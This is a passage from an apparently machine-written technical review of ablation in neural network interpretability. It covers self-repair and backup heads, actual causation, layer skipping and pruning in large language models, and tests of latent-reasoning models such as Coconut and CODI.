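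They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally work against the ablated head and do so less once it is removed. Some attention heads behave similarly, lowering the score of a word that earlier layers already favour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification to two such heads. Backup heads work differently.

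### Standing links and model size

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation comes from links already active in the ordinary run, although the word "repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. An ablation doesn't change the weights of later components, so each still computes the same function, but on a different input.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, which is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it has its value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

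E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others well, whereas a component that switched on only after the signal was lost would stay flat and then rise. The slope was negative in 52 of the components, so their support for the correct verdict grew as the signal weakened. B would fit this pattern if its contribution were 2 − 2λ, where λ is now the strength of A's signal. Its contribution would then be 0 in the ordinary run (λ = 1) and 2 once A is gone (λ = 0).

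Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response the team checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, although the two studies intervened on different kinds of component. The evidence for standing links comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights connected them to words about truth. This evidence shows that such links can produce self-repair, but not that all self-repair works this way.

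Compensation may also shrink as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name in six models from the Pythia family, again on indirect object identification. They split the result into

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the contribution they removed and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the combined response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of rescaling.

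When heads that had contributed 0.5 logits were zeroed, the rest of the 410-million-parameter model made up the entire loss, but in the 12-billion-parameter model 0.38 logits of the loss remained. One reason is that copy suppression normally lowered the answer's score by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so easing that suppression could offset less of the loss in the largest. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same trend.

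On this task, an answer that survives ablation is weaker evidence in a small model than in a large one that the ablated component was unused. Compensation also depends on factors other than size, since McGrath and colleagues saw 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts. It isn't known whether compensation keeps declining in models far larger than 12 billion parameters.

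### Causes that a simple test misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to an old problem in philosophy. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablating one component tests for this kind of dependence.

In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR gate has the same structure. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood, they call it preemption. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it without hers.

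Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because one component (A) keeps another (B) from contributing while A is active. He writes that simple ablation would discover A but miss B. That is true only when the compensation is partial, as it usually was in the experiments above. If B makes up for the whole loss, ablating A doesn't change the output, and the test misses both.

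Researchers had not found clear cases of simultaneous overdetermination in large language models when Mueller wrote. Several components usually contribute to the same effect, but each adds something measurable. He says a true case could arise if two neurons fed a unit whose output had levelled off, because removing either neuron would hardly change that output.

Causal dependence also doesn't always extend through a chain of causes. A tester may find that A affects B and that B affects the answer, yet removing A may not change the answer. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

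### What actual causation requires

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the layer that acts in the ordinary run or the ones that would compensate for its loss. They suggest that the theory of actual causality might help. It comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the version in Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016), a variable or set of variables X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

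1. X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is another value of X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken that other value while W kept its *actual* values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the simple counterfactual test. In the preemption case, W can be the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause.

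Suppose the network answers correctly whenever the score is at least 1. Ablating A leaves a score of 2, so the answer is still correct. If B is also held at its actual output of 0, the score falls to 0 and the network no longer answers correctly. A is therefore an actual cause of the answer, even though the network can produce the answer without it. The 7 in model B is also an actual cause of the answer 14, but it isn't necessary for that answer.

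When both rocks hit at once, holding either hit fixed leaves the bottle broken. Only changing both throws saves it, so this version of the definition counts the pair as the cause, while earlier versions count each throw as a cause by itself. To find actual causes, a tester must therefore be able to hold some components at their ordinary values and remove several components together.

### Removing sets and holding components fixed

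Removing components together reveals backup that removing them one at a time misses. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the total damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

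Larger ablations also disturb the model more, so this test needs a control. Kousar and Zia extended their size-matched comparison to pairs and groups of MambaVision's blocks. They found that the compensation depended on what the blocks had computed, not just on the size of the change.

The main obstacle is the number of possible sets, since a model with n parts has 2ⁿ of them. That is about a million for 20 parts and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing only pairs of those heads would take 10,296 ablations, but it would miss any effect that appears only when three or more heads are gone. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one part at a time.

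If the tester already suspects certain components of compensating, holding them fixed takes far fewer runs. After removing the three main heads, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their ordinary outputs. The correct name's lead shrank by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response had been preserving that much of the lead. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test, using heads that barely responded to the damage as a control, and found that some backup responses still protected the answer at every model size.

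Holding *everything* else fixed can hide a real dependence. In model A, the 7 affects the answer only through the layer that doubles it. If the tester removes the 7 but holds that layer at its ordinary output, the answer is still 14 and the 7 seems to have no effect. Early layers in the Chinchilla model likewise acted mostly through later layers, so they had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Halpern's definition avoids the problem because it needs only one suitable set W, and in model A the empty set is enough.

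Like other replacement values, a component's fixed output may also conflict with the rest of the run. B normally outputs 0 when A is present, but it might never output 0 when A is absent.

### Searching for the compensating component

Often the tester knows which component to ablate but not what might replace it. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much more each candidate matters once a chosen set S is gone:

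growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

In the example, removing B from the intact model changes nothing, but removing it after A causes a 2-point drop, so its growth is 2. For an idle component, both effects and the growth are 0. The team proves that a dormant backup and an idle component can have identical measurements in the intact model, including activation, gradient and the effect of ablating the component alone. So no score based only on those measurements can always distinguish the two.

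This search takes two measurements per candidate head plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 small. It separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the search's result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

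The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. In twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair the team measured by holding components fixed. The tester also has to choose S in advance.

### Removing any combination of idle parts

A stricter approach is to label some parts as idle for a given input and require that the output survive the removal of *any* combination of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this criterion to a model's weights instead of its hidden states. They approximate each weight matrix W by a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors:

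W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A second network estimates how important each piece is for a particular input and token position. Its estimate g_c runs from 0 (idle) to 1 (needed). The team then multiplies each piece by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. A needed piece always stays at full strength, while an idle one can have any strength from nothing to full. The criterion is that the output should stay approximately the same for *every* choice of the r values. Put another way, any set of pieces that includes all the needed ones should be enough to produce the output.

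Removing all idle pieces at once tests only one of these choices, the one where every r is 0. That can miss pieces that cancel each other out, just as removing one piece at a time can miss a backup:

| Case | Score change without A | Score change without B | Score change without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 3; B adds 3 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| A adds 3; B adds −3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

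If a tester removes only one piece at a time, both pieces will seem idle when one backs up the other. They will also seem idle if the tester only removes them together and their effects cancel. Neither conclusion holds under the any-combination criterion.

The stricter criterion also rules out a useless kind of explanation. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example that gives the right output by itself, and label it as needed for that example only. Removing all the other pieces would then reproduce the model's output every time, even though the invented pieces don't explain how the model works. The stricter criterion also requires the same output when any combination of the other pieces is left in, and those pieces would usually interfere with it.

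The criterion still doesn't identify which piece produced the answer in the ordinary run. In the backup case, a tester could label B as needed and A as idle. If B also makes up for partial removals of A, every permitted combination preserves the score, so this description meets the criterion even though A alone produced the answer. The tester could find the mistake only by holding B at its ordinary output.

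Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues choose some masks by drawing r values at random and others by gradient ascent, which adjusts the values step by step to change the output as much as possible. This adversarial search matters because random masks can do little damage on average even if a few combinations ruin the output.

The team applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. At each token position, the model needed on average about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use. Random masks raised its prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. With adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore changes the output severely, so the decomposition does not fully meet the criterion.

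Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness to ablation is too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 idle pieces each add a tiny amount of noise to a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that together they cancel. An adversary who keeps only the positive ones adds 50 to the score. To limit this when evaluating the decomposition, the team makes the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on any single input. They have no fixed standard for how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the ablations that people would realistically want to perform.

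## Skipping whole layers

Most transformers still produce sensible text when a tester leaves out one of their middle layers. This works because of the residual stream. Let x_ℓ be the stream before layer ℓ, and f_ℓ everything that layer adds, attention and MLP together. An ordinary step is

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

and a skipped step is

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ

When layer ℓ is skipped, the next layer still receives a vector of the right size, containing everything the earlier layers have added but not the update f_ℓ(x_ℓ). Skipping a layer is therefore a zero ablation of its update, and the resulting damage is a total effect, measured after any self-repair.

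Skipping a layer tests whether the model needs that layer's computation, not whether it needs the state at that layer. Suppose layer 10 of model A writes the 7 into the stream and layer 20 doubles it. If layer 15 does nothing for this sum, the model still answers 14 when that layer is skipped. But the 7 can reach layer 20 only through the state at layer 15, so erasing that state would make the answer wrong.

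Testing the state requires overwriting it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers and also mean-ablated one token's state at one layer at a time. On an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, ablations up to about the middle layer changed the answer's probabilities, while those in later layers had little effect. By then, the necessary information had apparently passed from earlier positions to later ones.

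### Routes through the network

A signal can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output. Skipping the second block closes the four routes that go through it and leaves four. If the blocks are linear, the routes are the terms of a sum:

(1 + f₃)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁) = 1 + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₂f₁ + f₃f₁ + f₃f₂ + f₃f₂f₁

Losing half the routes can change the output only slightly. If each block adds a tenth of its input, the full network multiplies its input by 1.1³ = 1.331, and the network without the second block multiplies it by 1.1² = 1.21. The four closed routes carried only about 9% of the output. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the output doesn't divide this neatly among routes.

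This view goes back to work on residual networks by Veit, Wilber and Belongie in 2016. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) credits them with showing that these networks behave like ensembles of much shallower ones.

### Deletion, replacement, exchange and early exit

| Intervention | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Leaves out layer i | Can the model do without this update? |
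| Replacement | Puts a copy of layer j in layer i's place | Can layer j do the work of layer i? |
| Exchange | Runs layers i and j in each other's places | Does the order of the two layers matter? |
| Early exit | Sends the state after layer i straight to the output step | Is the answer already there in a form the output step can use? |

Two layers can pass the exchange test even when the model's answer depends on both. If one layer adds a to the input x, the other adds b, and neither uses what the other added, then swapping them leaves the result unchanged, because x + a + b = x + b + a. Deleting the first layer would still remove a from the sum.

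Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity only from 6.2 to 9.1, and running layers 17 to 27 side by side instead of one after another raised it to 9.3, so the middle layers work fairly independently. Their contribution is still necessary, because the team could delete only a few layers before perplexity rose significantly.

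Exiting early after layer i is the same as deleting every later layer. If the answer stays the same, the output step can produce it from the state after layer i. If the answer changes, that state may still contain the original answer in a form that the later layers would have converted into one the output step can use.

A tester can also let only some tokens exit early. In *Skip-It?*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) consider models that answer questions about images, where the image tokens can stop at some layer while the text tokens continue. This is safe if the text positions hardly attend to the image positions in the remaining layers, because the image states then have almost no way to affect the text answer, whatever they contain.

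### Similar states and dispensable layers

Interest in deleting layers grew in 2024, mainly as a way to make models cheaper to run. ShortGPT, a method by Men and colleagues, removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output states. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although its performance in mathematics fell.

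Such results depend heavily on the model and on the choice of layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing 7 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 13.69 to 262.67 with ShortGPT, and to 27.92 with the paper's own method, which compares all pairs of layers.

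Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the state, but a small change to the state can make a large difference to the answer. Hartman and colleagues call the first property geometric redundancy and the second functional redundancy, and prove when one implies the other. For states of length 1, if the expected cosine distance between the states before and after a layer is below ε/2, then

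E‖E[Z | X_ℓ] − E[Z | X_(ℓ−1)]‖² < 2(α² + β²)ε

Here Z is the quantity to predict, and α and β limit how steeply the best prediction can change as either state changes. If the prediction is very sensitive to either state, α or β is large and the bound guarantees little.

### The 2026 comparison of protocols

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested which kind of score best identifies a layer that a tester can safely delete. The study measures replacement and exchange by their effect on the model's output. Let p be the model's ordinary distribution over next tokens, p_(i←j) the distribution with a copy of layer j in place of layer i, and p_(i↔j) the distribution with the two exchanged. The distances, which Garcia calls swap-KL, are averages over a set of prompts:

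d_replace(i, j) = max( E[KL(p ‖ p_(i←j))], E[KL(p ‖ p_(j←i))] )

d_exchange(i, j) = E[KL(p ‖ p_(i↔j))]

Garcia used each score to choose layers, deleted them without retraining, and measured perplexity on the same Wikipedia text. Garcia also tested Block Influence and CKA (centered kernel alignment), a similarity score that is 1 when one set of states is a rotated and rescaled copy of another. The table shows the rise in perplexity.

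| How the deleted layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange distance | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement distance | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

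On Qwen3-8B, using CKA to choose which layer to skip selected layer 7, which reduced performance by 9.6%, while using exchange distance selected layer 17, which reduced it by 2.5%. Garcia presents this as evidence that similar states don't make a layer redundant. The evidence from skipping a single layer is mixed, however, because Block Influence is also a similarity score and it also selected layer 17. The evidence is stronger for skipping three layers, where choosing by either similarity score did worse than choosing at random.

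On Llama-3.1-8B, exchange and replacement performed almost the same. Garcia attributes this to the model's low replacement distances between most neighbouring layers, which make either score a reasonable guide. But with three layers removed, choosing them at random worked just as well, so neither score was much help. The study tried only one random set of each size, so that baseline is uncertain.

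The Llama results also show why exchanging layers is no substitute for deleting them. Exchanging layers 25 and 26 changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.001, but deleting layer 25 raised perplexity by 9.2%. Garcia justifies using exchange distance by arguing that layers whose order doesn't matter make nearly independent contributions. That may be right, but independent contributions can still be large. Exchange distance can identify candidates for deletion with little compute, but measuring the effect of removing a layer requires deleting it.

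### Deep layers in larger models

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed layers one at a time from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each. Removing a single layer at the very start of the network raised perplexity above 10,000, making the model unusable. Beyond those first layers, the damage increased with depth. By this measure, the most dispensable layers are fairly early ones, whereas earlier work had identified deep ones.

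Csordás and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 70B help to explain this. They skipped one layer and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

change in layer ℓ = ‖u_ℓ − ū_ℓ‖ ÷ ‖u_ℓ‖

where u_ℓ is the layer's ordinary update and ū_ℓ its update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed the updates of the layers after it. It did change the prediction of the next token, about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The team then skipped layers only at earlier token positions and looked at the effect on later ones. Except for a few layers at the very top, the second half of the model had almost no effect there.

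So the deep layers seem to refine the prediction of the next token, each more or less independently, rather than prepare results for later tokens. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token, so it rises when Chen and Wei remove deep layers. The experiments used only ten maths problems, but the team found the same division when they passed intermediate states through the output step. The resulting predictions began to approach the final one about halfway through the model.

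### Multi-step problems

The apparent importance of deep layers also depends on how the tester scores the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. When they compared only the probabilities of the answer options, almost all the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, reduced accuracy sharply, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points.

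Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found similar drops in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers, which differed between models, sharply reduced accuracy on maths and programming, while summaries of news articles mostly stayed as good as before.

This doesn't show that those layers perform multi-step reasoning, because small errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, it solves the whole problem 82% of the time. If skipping a layer lowers the rate per step to 95%, it solves only 36%. Skipping a layer that only makes each step slightly more reliable would therefore greatly reduce accuracy on long problems while barely affecting single predictions.

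Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from written reasoning by asking for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, with no written steps. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy substantially even here, so part of the damage was to arithmetic itself. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused many more unmatched parentheses in the programs it wrote. Other failures come from repetition. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains (2025)* describes a pruned model that found the right candidate solution but then kept rechecking the same invalid cases. Shrestha and colleagues also saw repetitive text, but it didn't account for all the lost accuracy, because the text remained largely normal near some of the steepest drops.

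One might also expect problems with more steps to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens:

d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ ÷ Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the influence of layer ℓ. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in chained questions. They conclude that models don't solve subproblems in earlier layers and combine the results in later ones. That conclusion is too general, given the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. The test used 20 examples per level and could miss a short chain that fits within the same range of layers. But it does count against the idea that deep layers are a reserve for harder problems.

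### Skipping attention and rescaling the rest

A tester can also skip only part of a layer. Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Hopscotch*, removed attention blocks but kept the MLPs. To make up for the change, they gave every layer four trainable scaling factors. Leaving out normalisation, a layer becomes

x′ = b₁·Attn(x) + s₁·x

x_out = b₂·MLP(x′) + s₂·x′

In the original model, all four factors are 1, and setting b₁ to 0 removes the attention block. The method drops the block whose removal does the least harm, retrains the factors while leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeats.

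Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept on average 98.65% of its benchmark scores without four of its 32 attention blocks, and 97.08% without seven. These averages exclude a strict version of GSM8K that also requires the right answer format. The strict score rose from 66.9 to 75.8 without seven blocks, probably because the model learned the format when the team trained the factors on GSM8K problems. On the lenient version, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 79.4%.

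Removing four attention blocks near the middle of the model without rescaling lowered most benchmark scores by a few points but ruined performance on GSM8K. Scaling factors alone recovered much of that loss, even for blocks that the method had not selected. The factors are the same for every input, so they can't supply what a missing block would have computed about a particular problem. Much of the original damage must therefore have come from disturbing the later layers, as with other kinds of zero ablation.

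But rescaling changes what a skip tests, from whether the trained model needs the block to whether a slightly adjusted model could do without it. The adjustment may strengthen components that contributed little before.

Retraining a model after removing layers can teach it a new way to do the task, so recovered accuracy is weak evidence about what the original model relied on. If accuracy doesn't recover, the loss was hard to repair with that amount of training. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of a pruned Llama model on GSM8K solutions written by the original model. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, well below the original model's 79.3%.

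### Averages and combinations

A small average effect can hide a few inputs on which the layer is essential. *From Observation to Intervention (2026)* gives an example from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and activates a few of them for each token. It removed the seven most heavily weighted active experts in one layer at a time and measured how much the loss rose at 500 token positions. The median rise was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested. In layer 15, though, the 95th percentile was 2.63 nats, so at one position in twenty the correct token became at least 14 times less likely. In the other layers, the 95th percentile was at most 0.71 nats.

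Csordás and colleagues report the maximum effect of a skip rather than the mean because a model may use some late layers only rarely. But a maximum can depend on a single odd token. Reporting the median and a high percentile is safer, as is checking whether the badly affected inputs have something in common.

Skipping several layers together can also do more harm than their separate effects predict. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Because perplexity is an exponential, independent effects would multiply to an increase of 18.0%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. In Qwen3-8B, the least harmful single deletion raised perplexity by 2.5%, and the least harmful set of five raised it by 45.4%. So even if each of ten layers can be skipped alone with little effect, the model may need most of them.

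### Redundancy from the architecture

States in neighbouring layers would be similar even if every layer did something new, because each state contains the sum of all earlier updates. Suppose each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The state has length √10 after ten layers and √11 after eleven, and the cosine similarity between the two states is √(10/11) ≈ 0.95. Between the states after layers 30 and 31, it is 0.98. Block Influence therefore falls with depth, even though every layer's update is equally new.

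Gahtan and colleagues work this out for a whole network. They define its effective depth as

D = L ÷ (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, the sum runs over distances k from 1 to L − 1, and ρ(k) is the average CKA similarity between states k layers apart. If all the states are unrelated, D equals L, and if they are all the same, D is 1. With perpendicular updates like those above, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however many layers there are. A low value is therefore no sign that the model uses only two layers.

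They then compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same architecture but random weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, D/L was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights. Across nine models, the difference was at most 0.018. Most of the similarity between layers therefore comes from the architecture, so finding it in a trained model reveals little about what training produced.

This baseline measures only how similar the states are. It can't show the effect of deleting layers, because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose. Chen and Wei provide more direct evidence about deletion. They trained two networks on the same data, one with the usual design and one that normalises the residual stream after every update so that it can't keep growing. Removing an early layer did more damage in the second network. How well a model works without a layer therefore depends partly on the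 design of its residual stream, not only on the task.

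## Skipping the steps of latent reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces a word. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model reads each step back as new input. Latent reasoning models read back hidden vectors instead of words. A tester can leave those vectors out and see whether the answer changes.

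Most of these tests use two designs: Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, and CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

### How Coconut and CODI work

In both designs, a marker after the question starts the latent reasoning. Ordinarily, the model would turn the final-layer state at that position into a word and read the word back. Here it reads back the state:

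e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

where h_t is the final-layer state at the latest position and e_(t+1) is the next input vector. In Coconut, g leaves the state unchanged. In CODI, g is a small trained network with two layers. After a fixed number of these latent tokens, usually six, a second marker ends the latent reasoning and the model writes its answer.

Each latent token has already passed through every layer before it re-enters the model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so six latent tokens lengthen the longest path between question and answer from 12 layers to 84.

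*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how the two designs learn to do this differently. Coconut starts from a model that writes out its reasoning, and each training stage replaces one more written step with latent tokens until no written steps remain. Only the remaining words count towards the training loss, so nothing specifies what a latent token should contain. CODI trains the latent model alongside one that writes out its reasoning, and pulls the latent model's hidden state at one key token towards the writing model's state at the same token. Both designs therefore learn from worked solutions, unlike a model trained only on questions and answers.

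### Ending the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B with each design, using six latent tokens. They used three tasks, GSM8k-Aug, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. GSM8k-Aug consists of arithmetic word problems. The other two list rules about invented categories and ask what follows from them. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus.

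One experiment tested how many latent tokens a model needs by inserting the end marker early, after zero to five tokens, and comparing each answer with the one the model gives after all six. The *first match* is the smallest number of tokens that produces the same answer as all six. The *stable match* is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 12, 9, 14, 10, 14, 14 and 14 after zero to six tokens, its first match is at two tokens and its stable match is at four, or 67% of the six.

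For comparison, whole steps were removed from models that write out their reasoning. The table shows the average stable match as a share of the full reasoning.

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
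| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic tasks, the latent models almost always gave the same answer without any latent tokens as they did at the end, while the writing models needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach their final answer. PrOntoQA questions are true or false, so a guess matches the final answer half the time. This may be why written reasoning seems less necessary on PrOntoQA, but chance can't explain why the latent models' early and final answers matched so consistently.

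Dilgren and Wiegreffe also measured the probability of the final answer, because a model might give the same answer with less certainty. On the logic tasks, this probability was close to 1 however many latent tokens the model had used, but on arithmetic it rose with each additional token.

They also replaced every latent token with the average vector for its position. On the logic tasks, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, accuracy with GPT-2 fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI, and accuracy with Llama fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI. This fully ablates the vector that the model feeds back, but the layers at that position can still attend to the question and compute something about it, starting from the average vector.

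### One model with three ways of answering

If the logic tasks don't require latent tokens, the latent models' high accuracy on them is puzzling. On ProsQA, Coconut on GPT-2 got 98.0% right, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer directly. But Coconut, unlike the direct model, had also learned from worked solutions, and it had gone through its training data 50 times, twice as often.

To separate the effect of training from that of the latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. A marker in the prompt selects among these three modes. The training loss is the sum of their losses, plus CODI's matching term where it applies. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so a difference between the direct and latent modes must come from the latent tokens.

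| Method and task | Trained only to answer directly | Three-mode model, direct | Three-mode model, latent | Trained only for latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| CODI on GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Coconut on Llama, ProsQA | 87.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| CODI on Llama, ProsQA | 87.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
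| Coconut on GPT-2, arithmetic | 16.8% | 22.4% | 22.1% | 33.1% |
| CODI on GPT-2, arithmetic | 16.8% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| Coconut on Llama, arithmetic | 30.1% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
| CODI on Llama, arithmetic | 30.1% | 36.1% | 33.7% | 56.0% |

On ProsQA, training GPT-2 with Coconut produced 18 of the 22 points of improvement when the model used no latent tokens, and adding the tokens contributed nothing. Training also accounts for most of the gain in the other three ProsQA cases.

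The arithmetic results are more surprising. The early-stopping test had shown that latent models need some of their tokens for arithmetic, but in the three-mode models, latent reasoning clearly beat direct answers in only one of four cases, CODI on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention an earlier test by Cywiński and colleagues in which latent reasoning had a 4.9-point advantage in CODI on Llama, far less than the 26-point difference between the two separately trained models in the table.

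So part of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning on arithmetic also comes from training. It is unclear how much, because the three-mode models were 6 to 22 points worse at latent arithmetic than the dedicated ones. A model that also has to answer directly may use the same computation in latent mode and never learn to use the latent tokens as well as a dedicated model does.

### Removing the steps, with pause tokens as a control

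Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all latent tokens from trained models and added two controls. One control keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but replaces the latent tokens with pause tokens, which are placeholders whose learned input vectors are the same for every question. The model can compute at these extra positions, but it processes them in parallel, so the longest path through GPT-2 small stays at 12 layers. The other control is Coconut with a perturbed curriculum, in which 30% of the training examples come from a stage other than the current one.

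The table shows accuracy with the tokens and after their removal. The graph task is ProsQA.

| Model | GPT-2, graph task | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, graph task | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
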